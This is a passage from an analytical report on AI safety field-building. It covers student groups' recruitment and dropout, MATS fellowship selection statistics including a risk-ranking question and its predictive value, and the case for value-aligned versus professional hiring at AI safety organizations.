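| Technical, spring | 88 | 68 |
| Policy, spring | 27 | 21 |

In total, there were 359 applications and about 169 places. Around half of the technical students and 85% of the policy students were still attending at the end, so roughly 100 people finished. Some of the 15 people who got jobs had joined earlier, so dividing 15 by 100 would not give an accurate placement rate. Their destinations varied widely, and included METR, Meta's alignment team, the Georgia House of Representatives and temporary programmes such as MATS.

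Khire and colleagues give much of the credit to one-to-one conversations. The group's leaders have about four a week with newcomers. Parv Mahajan had dinner with Yixiong Hao, a co-director, and was helping to run the group about a week later. Mahajan then joined the Astra fellowship and is now chief of staff at METR. Glenn Matlin, a doctoral student, met them both to discuss his research and kept talking to them. He went on to MATS and is starting an organization. Matlin told Georgia Tech's news service that he treats the group as "a third lab" and recruits undergraduates there for his own projects.

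These are good results, but it's hard to tell how much the group caused them. Matlin was already a researcher when they met. Almost everyone who won a competitive fellowship or seems likely to stay in the field had shown an interest in AI safety early on, which suggests that the group is better at finding people ready to do this work than at persuading people who aren't. Finding them is still valuable if they start sooner or choose better projects as a result. But a group that copied Georgia Tech's methods at a university with fewer such students would probably place fewer people in the field.

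The group's leaders met about eight new faculty members, and at least six of them verbally promised to contribute to an AI safety research centre. The leaders also got a free room for the group's meetings.

Other efforts failed. The group put graduates of its course into six research projects mentored by organizers, but expects only two to produce anything publishable. Participants and organizers ran out of time, and people could easily agree to take part and then do little. The group then asked students to choose mentors from SPAR's list and spend a week or two on an idea of their own, and offered help contacting supervisors. No students continued with a project. Khire and colleagues wonder whether this is worth fixing, because people who can't work without constant prompting may not be suited to research.

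The UBC founders had similar trouble. They offered their students a project over a week's break, and nobody completed one. Two people came to a later one-day event, held just before final exams with no mentors. Some organizers still want students to start with projects. *AI safety groups should imitate career development clubs* describes a Columbia poster that invited students to talk about AI and attracted applicants, but not talented machine-learning students. It recommends copying a Berkeley club whose members spend 15 hours a week on technical work. An Oxford organizer replied that projects attract plenty of students who mainly want to build more capable AI, so Oxford made people take the reading course first. The Georgia Tech and UBC results suggest a more basic problem, which is that a project needs someone with the time and knowledge to supervise it.

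### Why students stop coming

Most courses lose many of their students before the end.

| Programme | Started | Still attending |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard and MIT introductory course, autumn 2022 | about 130 | about 60 |
| Harvard and MIT governance courses, autumn 2022 | 15 | 14 |
| Georgia Tech technical courses, 2025–26 | about 126 | about half |
| Georgia Tech policy courses, 2025–26 | about 43 | about 85% |
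| George Washington policy-writing course, spring 2026 | 12 | 5 |

The Harvard and MIT organizers counted participants before the term was over, so their final numbers may have been lower. Nearly everyone stayed in the policy reading courses, though these were small. The George Washington course required much more work, because each participant had to write a policy memo. In *Reflections on building an AI policy student group*, Robins (2026) says that students often skipped workshops or arrived without having done the work. Robins would replace the course with a reading group.

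Doing the readings in session avoids the second problem but doesn't prevent dropout. Harvard and MIT did this in 2022 and still lost more than half of their students. Regular contact may matter more. Georgia Tech and UBC both ran groups based on the ARENA curriculum. Georgia Tech offered mentoring on request to about 40 people, and only two still work with the group. UBC brought 15 people together every Thursday evening, with dinner and a doctoral student to answer questions. Few dropped out, but they learned slowly, and most got only halfway through the first part.

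Organizers disagree about what to teach first. In 2022 many Harvard and MIT students said their favourite topic was research into what happens inside models, which came in the seventh and eighth weeks, after many others had left. The organizers decided to introduce technical material sooner, though the students who left might not have shared this preference. Organizers at Georgia Tech are instead cutting technical detail to make room for strategy and the reasons to care. A group could settle this question by trying both approaches in different sections and comparing the reactions, as Harvard and MIT sometimes did with readings.

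Students who stay don't necessarily change their plans. The UBC founders asked participants how strongly they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The average rose from 3.41 among 22 people in the first session to 3.69 among 16 people in the last. The absence of the other six could explain all of that small rise if their average answer at the start was about 2.7. Josh, who had expected good arguments to be enough, suspected that students either thought the jobs were out of reach or needed months or years to absorb the case.

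### Finding successors and graduate students

Student organizers graduate, and a group that recruits future researchers may have nobody who wants to replace them. Groups that are better at getting their members jobs also lose potential organizers faster. *Mistakes I made running an AI safety student group* describes how Oxford's group attracted clever technical students who found research more interesting and prestigious than organizing tasks such as booking rooms. The author, who took over because nobody else seemed willing to, felt stressed and unsuited to the job for much of the year. At UBC, only one student from the first term's course wanted to help teach it in the second. Robins founded the George Washington group in their final semester and left along with two other main organizers.

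In *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, Yixiong and Parv describe the group at Georgia Tech and recommend writing instructions for every recurring task and keeping a directory of contacts. The group invites promising graduates of each course to become organizers, and more than 90% of its organizers and active members have come through the course. New organizers now do a two-week trial, then meet regularly with an experienced organizer. The trial shows whether people answer messages and finish jobs, which is hard to learn from an interview.

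Yixiong and Parv estimate that a good first-year undergraduate needs at least two years to become useful in technical work, while most graduate students only need to redirect their research. Jeyapragasan found that AI safety groups attract more graduate students than EA groups do, but the organizers of the 13 groups still found them hard to recruit. At Georgia Tech, 15 of the 126 people accepted onto the technical courses were doctoral students, and the reading group for graduate students has about five regulars. Some organizers suggest asking graduate students to teach or mentor, because an introductory course offers little to someone who already reads research papers.

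### Weaker habits of argument

Jeyapragasan favoured AI safety groups but conceded that they had put less emphasis on careful reasoning, and that raising the topic there felt slightly unnatural. McCurdy had the same concern. An EA course makes students compare causes, so they at least practise changing their minds. Students on an AI safety course have already chosen their cause, and may spend eight weeks hearing reasons to worry from facilitators who agree with one another. Neither Jeyapragasan nor McCurdy had measured the difference.

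University EA clubs don't set a very high standard for AI safety groups to follow. In *University EA groups need fixing*, a former club president writes that every highly engaged EA they knew had concluded that AI safety was the most pressing problem. They also admit feeling like a failure after a retreat that convinced nobody to take EA seriously, even though they knew that convincing people wasn't supposed to be the goal.

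Groups that welcome every view can end up focusing on present harms instead of catastrophic risks. UBC's group included bias and deepfakes in its definition of AI safety, and members who wanted to talk mostly about present harms came to outnumber the founders. The founders advise anyone who cares most about catastrophe to start small and establish that focus before expanding. George Washington's group didn't require members to believe in existential risk, or even that AGI was possible, and most of its memos were on subjects such as deepfakes and mental-health chatbots. Robins still wouldn't ask members to agree about extinction, but would make sure they understood the arguments.

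University groups can teach the arguments without demanding agreement by letting students watch experts disagree. In 2022 the Harvard and MIT groups held a debate on whether research into reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, does more good than harm. The organizers then worked on a joint document explaining the disagreement. Beginners who see safety researchers argue about whether work in their own field is useful will find it easier to question the usefulness of their own projects.

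## Selecting people for courses and fellowships

An introductory course can often take most of the students who apply, including those who doubt that AI is dangerous, but research fellowships turn most applicants away. SPAR received 6,000 applications in its latest 2026 round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, according to Kairos, which runs the programme. Many of the new applications were weak, though the number of strong ones also grew, more slowly. Kairos has had to automate much of its screening. It expects to accept well over 500 people, perhaps one applicant in ten or twelve.

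*The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* reports that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 1,184 completed applications for the sixth cohort and 2,210 for the tenth, in summer 2026. That is a much smaller rise than the twentyfold one Transformer reported, so the two were probably counting different things. The summer 2026 programme had roughly 120 places, or about one for every eighteen applicants. A programme this selective has a lot of influence over who enters the field, and a badly chosen test can do more damage than it could when a third of applicants got in.

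### Skill, motivation and agreement

A selector can ask whether applicants can do the work, want to reduce the risks of AI, and share the programme's view of which risks matter most. A gifted engineer may want to make AI safer but think that biased hiring software is the main danger. Another may agree with the programme that extinction is the worst risk but want the fellowship mainly as a route to a well-paid capabilities job. A test of agreement would reject the first engineer and admit the second.

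Testing applicants for skill keeps mentors from spending three months with someone who can't run an experiment. Testing for motivation is meant to keep out people who will leave for capabilities work. Testing for agreement about catastrophic risks matters for prioritization, because a fellow who thinks the risks are imaginary is unlikely to choose a project that reduces them.

In its advice to applicants, *How to get into MATS*, MATS asks for people "genuinely committed to alignment, security, and responsible governance" and not just to a career in AI, and expects them to already know the main arguments about risk. It also discourages people who mainly want a credential or a line on their résumé. But MATS's *Summer 2026* page says applicants don't need previous experience in AI safety, so someone who has never joined an EA or AI safety group can apply, provided they have done some reading.

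The right test also depends on what a place costs. For its Winter 2027 programme, MATS offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 of computing and free housing, along with a mentor's time. A place on a student group's reading course costs a few dinners. Course organizers therefore lose less by admitting someone who turns out to be uninterested than by rejecting someone who would have become keen. Testing for agreement before an introductory course would also be odd, because students would need to hold the conclusions before hearing the arguments. Organizers can reasonably ask whether applicants have the necessary background and will turn up every week.

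### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

Before summer 2026, each MATS research stream (a group of projects under one or more mentors) reviewed its own applicants. MATS centralized much of this review for the summer 2026 cohort, then published an analysis of the results. *MATS fellow selection* (2026) has no named author, and several of its written summaries disagree with its tables, which are more reliable.

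In the first stage, applicants described their background, experience and motivation and chose one or more tracks, such as empirical research, theory or policy. MATS had shortened the form so that most people could finish it in one or two hours. A language model then screened out the applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard, which was fewer than one in ten.

In the second stage, language models graded each remaining application against a set of written criteria. For the empirical track, by far the largest, MATS combined the grades as follows:

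- Overall score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills
- Technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Before adding up the total, MATS multiplied the research-skills grade by 1.0 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the streams they wanted, 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area, and 0.60 if it was distant. Suppose all grades are out of 10, and an applicant gets 8 for research, 6 for machine-learning engineering, 7 for software, 5 for mathematics and 6 for soft skills. Technical execution comes to 3.0 + 2.1 + 1.0, or 6.1. With directly relevant experience, the overall score is 4.0 + 2.1 + 0.9, or about 7.0. With distant experience, it falls to about 5.4, a loss of 1.6 points, which is more than a perfect soft-skills grade could add. The formula therefore puts a good physicist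 who wants to change fields at a disadvantage, whatever their reasons for changing.

In the third stage, the remaining applicants applied to specific streams. Mentors read their answers, invited some of them to interviews or work tests, and ranked the people they wanted. MATS made offers to the people near the top and put others on a waiting list. *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers.

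| Stage reached | People | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached mentors' review | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got an interview, work test or other serious attention from a mentor | 519 | 23.6% |
| Appeared on at least one mentor's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

According to MATS's summary, about 600 people reached the mentors, but its table lists 804. The skill score accounted for most rejections (1,187 people). The score included no grade for motivation or views about risk, so these could affect the outcome only through the first screen and the mentors' judgement.

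According to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, mentors who study the inner workings of models (interpretability) favoured mathematics and research skill, while those working on ways to control untrustworthy models favoured software engineering and soft skills. Neel Nanda, who mentors one of the interpretability streams, selects applicants separately, using a research task of 12 hours or more. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open*, Nanda says this finds the best applicants and not just "those who look good on paper". Fourteen of Nanda's trainees fell short on the central skill score, but mentors still ranked eight of them, mostly through Nanda's own process. Nanda was largely confirming an earlier judgement, so this isn't independent proof that the central score was wrong. A long trial does let a mentor see someone work, which grading a résumé doesn't, but people with full-time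 jobs or children may not have 12 hours to spare.

### Asking applicants to rank the risks

The first-stage form also asked applicants to put several AI risks in order. MATS scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference order.

A simple way to score such a question is to count the pairs of risks that an applicant puts in the same order as the reference. Suppose the reference order is loss of control of AI, AI-assisted pandemics, mass unemployment and biased lending, which gives six pairs. An applicant who swaps only the first two risks gets five pairs right and scores 83 out of 100. An applicant who puts biased lending first and leaves the others in order gets three pairs right and scores 50. These risks and this formula are only an illustration, and MATS may have calculated its scores differently.

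This question tests beliefs about priorities without asking about EA. A security engineer who has never heard of EA can score 100, and an EA member who disagrees with the reference order can score badly. It may still favour people from EA groups, who have spent a lot of time comparing risks and have probably heard the expected answer. A researcher who came to AI safety through work on bias, like the physics professor in Buenos Aires, would probably score lower.

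*Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* divides the 2,199 applicants with a score into fifths. Below, "chosen" means that at least one mentor put the applicant on a ranked list, whether or not an offer followed.

| Agreement with the reference order | Applicants | Average score | Got serious attention from a mentor | Chosen by a mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 449 | 40.5 | 15.8% | 3.8% |
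| Second fifth | 438 | 57.9 | 18.5% | 5.3% |
| Middle fifth | 440 | 69.7 | 26.1% | 8.4% |
| Fourth fifth | 449 | 81.2 | 26.9% | 10.5% |
| Highest fifth | 423 | 94.8 | 30.7% | 15.1% |

Mentors chose applicants in the highest fifth about four times as often as those in the lowest. But 85% of the people who agreed most closely with the reference order were on no mentor's list, though earlier stages had probably removed many of them before mentors could consider them.

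MATS summarizes the relationship with the AUC ("area under the curve"). If one applicant whom mentors chose and one whom they didn't are picked at random, the AUC is the probability that the chosen applicant has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. A useless score has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. The risk ranking's AUC was 0.646 (95% confidence interval 0.607 to 0.688), so the chosen applicant would have the higher score in about 65 of 100 such pairs. The ranking clearly does better than chance, but not well enough to justify rejecting an individual on that basis alone.

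MATS also asked applicants about their past AI safety activities, such as courses and research programmes. The number of kinds of activity had an AUC of only 0.525. This may be because someone who tried three things for a weekend each would count for more than someone who spent a year on one project. The result is good news for newcomers, since a programme that gave points for activities would favour people whose university happened to have an active group. However, the analysis gives two different AUCs for applicants to the empirical track who reached the mentors, 0.518 on one page and 0.572 on another.

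The time applicants had spent on AI safety was a better predictor, with an AUC of 0.597, though MATS could extract a usable figure from only 1,235 applications. The written summary describes both this measure and the activity count as close to chance, which understates the predictive value of time spent.

According to the same summary, the risk ranking adds little once applicants reach the mentors. But among empirical applicants at that stage, its AUC was still 0.612, surprisingly good for one simple question when the elaborate skill score had an AUC of 0.678. *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* estimates how much the question adds for a programme that already grades skill. Using both scores raised the AUC from 0.678 to 0.705, but the confidence interval for the improvement runs from −0.006 to 0.062, so the ranking may add something useful or nothing.

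### What a cut-off would cost

A programme with too many applicants might reject everyone whose ranking score falls below a cut-off. The percentages above work out to about 17, 23, 37, 47 and 64 chosen applicants in the five fifths, or 188 in total. Adding up the fifths below a cut-off gives the number of chosen applicants it would have rejected.

| Applicants rejected | Number removed | Chosen applicants lost | Share chosen among those who remain |
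|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 8.5% |
| Lowest fifth | 449 | about 17 (9%) | 9.8% |
| Two lowest fifths | 887 | about 40 (21%) | 11.3% |
| Three lowest fifths | 1,327 | about 77 (41%) | 12.7% |

Dropping the two lowest fifths would remove 887 of the 2,199 applicants (40%), including about 40 of the 188 whom mentors chose. Dropping 887 applicants at random would remove about 76 of those 188. Using the question to screen applicants would therefore lose roughly half as many of the people mentors wanted as a random cut, but still about one in five of them.

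How much that matters depends partly on how much better the rejected people are than their replacements from further down the lists. The difference could be small for a mentor with many similar candidates and large for one who had found a single exceptional mathematician. About 148 chosen applicants would remain after the cut, and MATS made 126 offers, so it could probably still have filled its cohort, though some mentors would have lost their favourites. Dropping a third fifth would leave only about 111, fewer than the number of offers.

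The cut would mainly save mentors' time, because language models already do most of the early grading. Mentors seriously considered about 152 applicants in the two lowest-scoring fifths and chose 40 of them, or 26%. In the other three fifths, they seriously considered about 366 and chose 148, or 40%. Low scorers therefore made up nearly a third of the applicants whom mentors seriously considered. They were less likely to be chosen, but mentors chose enough of them that considering them was not a waste of time.

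SPAR has more applicants per staff member, so it might accept losing more of the people it would have chosen in order to remove more applicants. Cutting only the lowest fifth is easier to defend than also cutting the second fifth. The first cut removes about 26 applicants for each person lost who would have been chosen, while the second removes only about 19 more for each additional loss. A programme would need to check these rates on its own applicants first, because people who apply to a part-time remote course may answer quite differently from people who apply to MATS.

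### Conformity, coaching and connections

Mentors' choices are a convenient outcome to predict, but they are a poor test of whether applicants who agree with the reference order make better researchers. Most mentors probably rank the risks in roughly that order themselves, and they may prefer applicants who think as they do. If mentors or the first-stage screener could see the ranking scores, part of the relationship would come from the scores influencing their decisions. In either case, the AUC could be well above 0.5 even if people who disagree about the risks make equally good researchers.

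Somebody also has to write the reference order, and if it is wrong, the programme will turn away some of the people most likely to notice the mistake. EA has changed its priorities before, and each change had to start with people who disagreed with the majority. An applicant who has spent years studying authoritarian states might rank the misuse of AI by governments above loss of control, and a numerical score can't distinguish that applicant from one who guessed.

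Applicants can also learn the answer. An introductory course teaches roughly which risks the field takes most seriously, and friends who applied last year can tell them the rest. The question worked as well as it did in summer 2026 partly because few applicants could have prepared for it. After a programme publishes its results, as MATS has, a high score may show mainly that the applicant prepared. MATS forbids applicants to use language models to write any part of an application unless a particular test allows it, and says that it monitors for this. But a chatbot's help is hard to detect in an essay, and harder still in a ranked list of risks, which contains almost no writing to examine.

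Asking for reasons would make it harder to coach applicants for the question. Applicants could rank the risks, explain their top choice in 200 words, and then give the best argument against it. Graders would score the arguments regardless of whether they agreed with the ranking. Applicants worried mainly about present harms could do well if they understood why others worry about extinction, while those who had memorized the approved order would struggle with the counterargument. These answers would take longer to grade and leave more room for favouritism, so at least two people should mark a sample without seeing names or universities.

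MATS has moved partly in this direction. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026), by someone who joined a stream run by OpenAI's safety team that autumn, describes early essays on past work and on how applicants think about AI safety. For Winter 2027, MATS asks for two answers of about 200 to 600 words and adds a 20-minute reasoning test. Its description of the form doesn't mention ranking risks.

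The same writer got in with no machine-learning or AI safety experience on their résumé, although they had written three research papers in other fields. They did badly on a coding test and were rejected by eight of the nine streams they applied to. They thought a detailed research proposal had won them the interview. One successful applicant's guess is weak evidence about what mentors want, but their admission shows that an outsider can get in. The whole process took them 35 to 40 hours, so it also tested persistence.

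For newcomers, a lack of connections may be a bigger obstacle than the risk ranking. *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that mentors chose 19.6% of the 250 applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organization, compared with 7.2% of other applicants. Some of this advantage must be deserved, because people with such referees have often done research in the field. But the advantage seems smaller during the programme. *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports that mentors in the ninth cohort rated fellows with such a referee 7.65 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.31 for the others. Knowing about the referee added nothing to what reviewers had already learned from the rest of the application.

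MATS's analysis nevertheless recommends pointing out these references to mentors more prominently, as an easy way to tell that someone is already in the field. A programme that wants to recruit beyond EA and neighbouring communities has reason to do the opposite, for example by hiding the referee's employer until a mentor has read the applicant's work. A warm letter from an unknown chemistry professor would then get the same attention as one from a famous safety lab.

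### Whether applications predict good work

Good selection should find people who do good work and keep doing it. MATS has some evidence about the quality of fellows' work, because mentors rate them on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares the average of these ratings with what MATS knew when people applied, such as coding scores, education and, in later cohorts, reviewers' grades. It uses R², the share of the variation in ratings that a statistical model accounts for.

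| Cohort | Fellows | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 57 | 0.077 |
| Eighth | 67 | 0.339 |
| Ninth | 55 | 0.264 |

MATS says in its summary that application features explain less than 25% of the variation in every cohort, but the table shows at least 25% for two of the three cohorts. The true figures are probably lower than those in the table, because MATS tested each model on the same few dozen people it was fitted to, which exaggerates how much the model explains. Most of the variation came from things that reviewers couldn't see in an application or that hadn't happened yet, such as how well the fellow got on with the mentor and whether the project worked.

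Reviewers graded motivation in the eighth and ninth cohorts. Their grades for research independence, publications, technical execution and AI safety motivation together gave an R² of 0.161 and 0.183, according to *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*. That is better than nothing, but because these figures combine all four grades, a selector can't tell from them whether the judgement about motivation helped.

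The coding test shows why predicting admission isn't enough reason to trust a measure. Across the three cohorts, the test predicted who got in with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.78, higher than the risk ranking's. But *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found almost no relationship between coding scores and mentors' later ratings, with correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. People with higher scores got somewhat lower ratings for commitment to the mission (correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14).

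Mentors rated only the people who got in, so their ratings don't establish that coding ability doesn't matter or that good coders care less about safety. Imagine a fellowship that gives applicants up to 10 points each for coding and motivation and admits anyone with at least 12 in total. An applicant with 9 for coding needs only 3 for motivation, while one with 4 for coding needs 8. Among the fellows, strong coders will tend to be less motivated, even if the two qualities are unrelated among applicants. Also, once a test has removed the people who can't code, small differences in coding ability among the rest may not matter much. MATS's analysis recommends dropping the coding test or giving it less weight. That may be right for choosing between good candidates, but the ratings can't show what would happen if MATS admitted people who code badly.

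Mentors' ratings also don't separate motive from ability well. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single general impression accounted for 60% to 69% of the variation across the four ratings, depending on the cohort. A mentor who likes a fellow's experiments tends to rate the fellow's commitment highly too, so a skilled fellow who plans to leave for a capabilities team could easily get excellent marks.

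Nobody has published a comparison between the risk ranking and later performance. MATS produced its analysis in May 2026, before mentors had rated the summer cohort. Those fellows have now finished the main programme, so MATS could compare mentors' ratings of low and high scorers. If offers followed the same pattern as mentors' choices, about 27 of the 126 offers went to people in the two lowest fifths, which is enough to detect a large difference in performance but not a small one. The comparison also wouldn't show whether fellows choose important problems when no mentor is choosing for them, and finding people who will is the main reason for asking about priorities.

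Some people at MATS want stricter tests of commitment. The analysis cites a memo by Chris Ackerman that favours filtering fellows more aggressively for their interest in AI safety, and outsiders have questioned how well some participants understand the risks. A programme could reserve a few places for people who do very well on a research task but rank the risks unusually, and follow them for two or three years alongside the other fellows before tightening its standards. Until someone has tried this, it is better to ask a capable applicant with a low ranking score for an explanation than to reject them.

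## Hiring for shared values or for professional skill

AI safety organizations often look for staff who are "aligned" with them, because an employee may stay for years, see confidential results and eventually choose other people's projects, whereas a fellow who turns out badly leaves after a few months. Under value-aligned hiring, an employer chooses staff partly because they share its moral aims or priorities. Under professional hiring, it chooses them for skill and experience and asks only for ordinary commitment to the job. The debate between the two approaches is confused because employers use "alignment" to mean belonging to EA, caring about the organization's mission or sharing its view of strategy.

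### Three meanings of alignment

EA membership is the easiest of these to check. Employers can ask on an application form whether someone has attended EA conferences, run a student group or pledged a tenth of their income. The answers matter for a job supporting EA groups. They are less useful for other jobs, because a loyal member of EA may think malaria deserves more attention than AI.

Caring about the mission means wanting AI not to kill or disempower people, and being willing to accept some inconvenience to help prevent that. People can care in this way without holding any particular philosophy. Since every applicant says they care, interviewers learn more by asking what applicants have done when caring required a sacrifice, such as turning down a better-paid job or reporting a fault that their manager wanted to hide.

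Sharing a view of strategy means agreeing about how to reduce the danger from AI. METR's evaluations, for example, only help if companies and governments act on them. Someone who thinks only a ban will work may care about the danger as much as anyone at METR and still be miserable working there. An interviewer can test for this by describing two projects, saying there is money for only one, and asking the applicant which they would choose and what would change their mind. A good answer shows that the applicant understands the strategy, which is usually enough. Agreement matters mainly for people who will set the organization's direction.

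Asking applicants which EA events they have attended is a poor way to find out whether they care about AI risk. An interviewer who relies on this question could reject a security engineer who has just left a well-paid job to work on the problem and favor someone who regularly goes to conferences because they enjoy the company. Interviewers can also mistake inexperience for indifference, because people new to the field don't yet know the terms its members use to express concern.

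### Why motive matters when nobody can check the work

Safety research is hard to supervise. If a researcher finds no sign of deception in a model, the model may be honest or the test may have been careless, and the supervisor may not learn which for years. The employer therefore has to rely on the researcher wanting to get it right.

*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), by the economists Besley and Ghatak, uses a model with one employer and one worker to work out how much difference such a motive makes.

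1. The employer values the success of a project at π. The worker chooses how much effort to make, e, which is also the probability that the project succeeds. Effort costs the worker e²/2, so each extra bit is harder than the last. The employer can't observe effort.
2. The employer can observe whether the project succeeded, and pays a bonus, b, if it did. The worker may also care about the project for its own sake, which makes success worth a further θ to them. The worker therefore chooses e = b + θ.
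3. The employer keeps π − b from a success, so it picks the bonus that makes (π − b) × (b + θ) as large as possible. If the worker has no better offer elsewhere, the best bonus is (π − θ)/2, or nothing if the worker values success even more than the employer does.
4. With that bonus, the project's chance of success is (π + θ)/2.

Suppose that success is worth 0.6 to the employer. The last column shows what happens if the employer can't tell whether the project succeeded and so can't pay a bonus for it.

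| Worker | Own value of success (θ) | Best bonus | Chance of success with the bonus | Chance of success without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the employer's mission | 0.3 | 0.15 | 45% | 30% |
| Cares more about a different mission | 0.1 | 0.25 | 35% | 10% |
| Works only for money | 0 | 0.30 | 30% | 0% |

With a bonus, a worker who shares the mission does better than one who works only for money, and costs half as much. The differences are much larger without a bonus. Safety research is closer to the no-bonus case, because a bonus for papers or alarming findings would reward whatever looks like success.

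The zero in the bottom corner is too low, because people who work for money also want a good reference, fear losing their jobs and take some pride in their work. Besley and Ghatak also assume that all workers are equally able and that the employer can see what each of them cares about, neither of which is true of job applicants.

The model can include skill if each unit of effort raises the chance of success by k instead of by 1, with a higher k for a more skilled worker. The worker then chooses e = k(b + θ), and the chance of success is k²(b + θ). To match the worker in the top row, the worker in the middle row needs a k of about 1.13 when the employer can pay a bonus and about 1.73 when it can't. A 13% difference in skill between two applicants is common, but a 73% difference is large. Skill can therefore make up for a weaker motive, but the worker needs far more of it when nobody can measure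 the results.

In this model, the worker is motivated by wanting one particular project to succeed. That motive depends on the employer's mission and perhaps its strategy, and a worker can have it without belonging to EA. The argument is also much weaker for jobs with visible results, such as accounting, where an auditor will probably find any mistakes.

### Promotion and self-serving staff

Employers also care about motive because people rarely stay in the job they applied for. In a small, fast-growing organization, someone hired to book venues may be running a programme two years later. Besley and Ghatak suggest that promoting insiders may help an organization preserve its mission, but this only works if the insiders care about the mission. Few ambitious people would stay with an employer that hired them purely for skill and never let them work on strategy. Another organization might also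 give them a strategic job later because of their experience in the field.

This is a good reason to consider motive when promoting someone, but a weaker reason not to hire a capable events manager in the first place. By the time of a promotion, the employer has watched the person work for a year or two and knows far more than it could learn from an interview.

Organizations can also become less effective as they grow. Managers ask for staff they don't need, report flattering figures, or start projects that will look good until those managers have moved on. An evaluator who hopes to work at a frontier lab might soften a critical report about its latest model. Staff who want the evaluation to be right have a reason to object, even when objecting hurts their careers.

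The fraud at FTX showed that shared values don't replace audits. Colleagues who admire each other's motives may check each other's work less carefully, so an organization that hires for values needs ordinary controls at least as much as any other.

### What outsiders bring

The simplest argument for professional hiring is that most good candidates are outside the effective altruism movement. Suppose 30 people who could do a job well apply for it, and three of them are effective altruists. If the employer could rank them perfectly, the best of the 30 would on average be better than about 97% of people qualified for the job, while the best of the three would be better than only 75%. Real interviews are much less accurate, so employers gain less by choosing among candidates, but an employer who considers only the three still gives up most of that gain.

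Outsiders also have experience that a young movement lacks. METR needed somebody who could teach its managers to lead teams and deal with poor performance, and admitted in its *Director of Operations* advertisement that it had "a significant gap in this area". People learn these skills by managing staff for years, which few members of student EA groups have done. The same is true of government. When MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, some complained that technically strong candidates for policy jobs didn't know which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. They thought much of this knowledge comes only from working in government.

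An organization whose staff all think alike may also find it hard to change course. In Besley and Ghatak's model, an employer can reject a new approach it values more because its staff value it less. Suppose a change of research direction would raise the value of success to the employer from 0.6 to 0.7, but would lower its value to the staff from 0.3 to 0.15 because they joined for the old direction. The chance of success would fall from 45% to 42.5%, and the employer's expected gain after the bonus would fall from about 0.20 to 0.18. The employer therefore keeps the old direction, though it would switch if the staff were equally keen on both. An AI safety organization that hires only believers in one research agenda should expect the same difficulty if the agenda starts to fail.

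Favouritism is hard to separate from good judgement in hiring. MATS Research found that employers were most persuaded by having worked with a candidate or by a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague. This was sensible, because they had few people to supervise new staff and a bad hire would waste that time. They had also learned to ignore professors who praise every student highly. But candidates can only get such a recommendation if they already know someone the employer trusts. An employer who relies on these recommendations will therefore hire mostly from the communities that built the field, even with no interest in anyone's philosophy.

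Rejecting applicants for poor "fit" is unfair to outsiders, who often can't tell why they failed. Someone told that their budgeting was weak could take a course, but without that explanation they may spend months learning the field's vocabulary instead. An employer that requires agreement with its strategy should describe the strategy in the advertisement, so that people who disagree know not to apply.

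### What 492 applications to an EA organization show

There is little evidence on whether EA members make better employees. The closest evidence is an analysis by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) of 492 applicants for eight jobs it advertised in 2021 and 2022, from software engineer to community liaison. On the form, applicants could tick any of 11 kinds of involvement in EA, such as leading a group, reading its online forum or attending an EA Global conference.

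Each additional kind of involvement was associated with a 1.21-fold increase in the odds of passing the screening interview (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing). Of the 492 applicants, 86 (17.5%) passed. For an applicant with that average chance, one more kind of involvement was associated with a rise of about three percentage points, and three more with a rise of about ten. For the trial task, a sample of work that applicants did for CEA, the odds ratio was 1.17.

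These figures can't show that involvement in EA makes people better at their jobs, because CEA measured who passed, not how well they worked afterwards. The odds ratio would look the same if its hiring managers simply liked applicants from EA. CEA also counted everyone who never reached the interview as having failed it, including outsiders whom a manager rejected on their résumés alone. CEA notes that most of the disadvantage for people with no EA involvement arose before the interview.

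Even if the result does reflect ability at CEA, it may not carry over to AI safety, because the jobs differ. Having been in a student EA group helps someone advise such groups for CEA, so involvement is relevant experience for that job. It would be less relevant at an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

The ticks were a rough guide even to who would pass. CEA built a statistical model that used all of them to predict success on the trial task. Its reported accuracy implies that it would have picked out about 228 of the 492 applicants as likely to pass, of whom only about 52 did. CEA advises hiring managers not to filter strongly on what applicants report about their involvement.

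Contrary to what CEA intended, applicants who said they had chosen a job or degree based on EA principles had less than half the odds of passing the interview or the trial task, after the analysis controlled for their other involvement in EA. Ben West, who commented on the findings for CEA, suspects that committed members apply a stricter standard to themselves before ticking this box than people on the edge of the movement do. An employer who asks applicants how devoted they are to reducing AI risk could run into the same problem.

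A study of job performance would have to follow people after they were hired. The experiment on village health promoters in Uganda did this, and the most public-spirited recruits performed better. Nobody has done a study like this of AI safety staff.

### Empty jobs and rejected professionals

Employers complain that they can't find staff, while capable people complain that they can't get into the field. Both complaints grew in 2025 and 2026, and they mostly concern experienced people and non-researchers.

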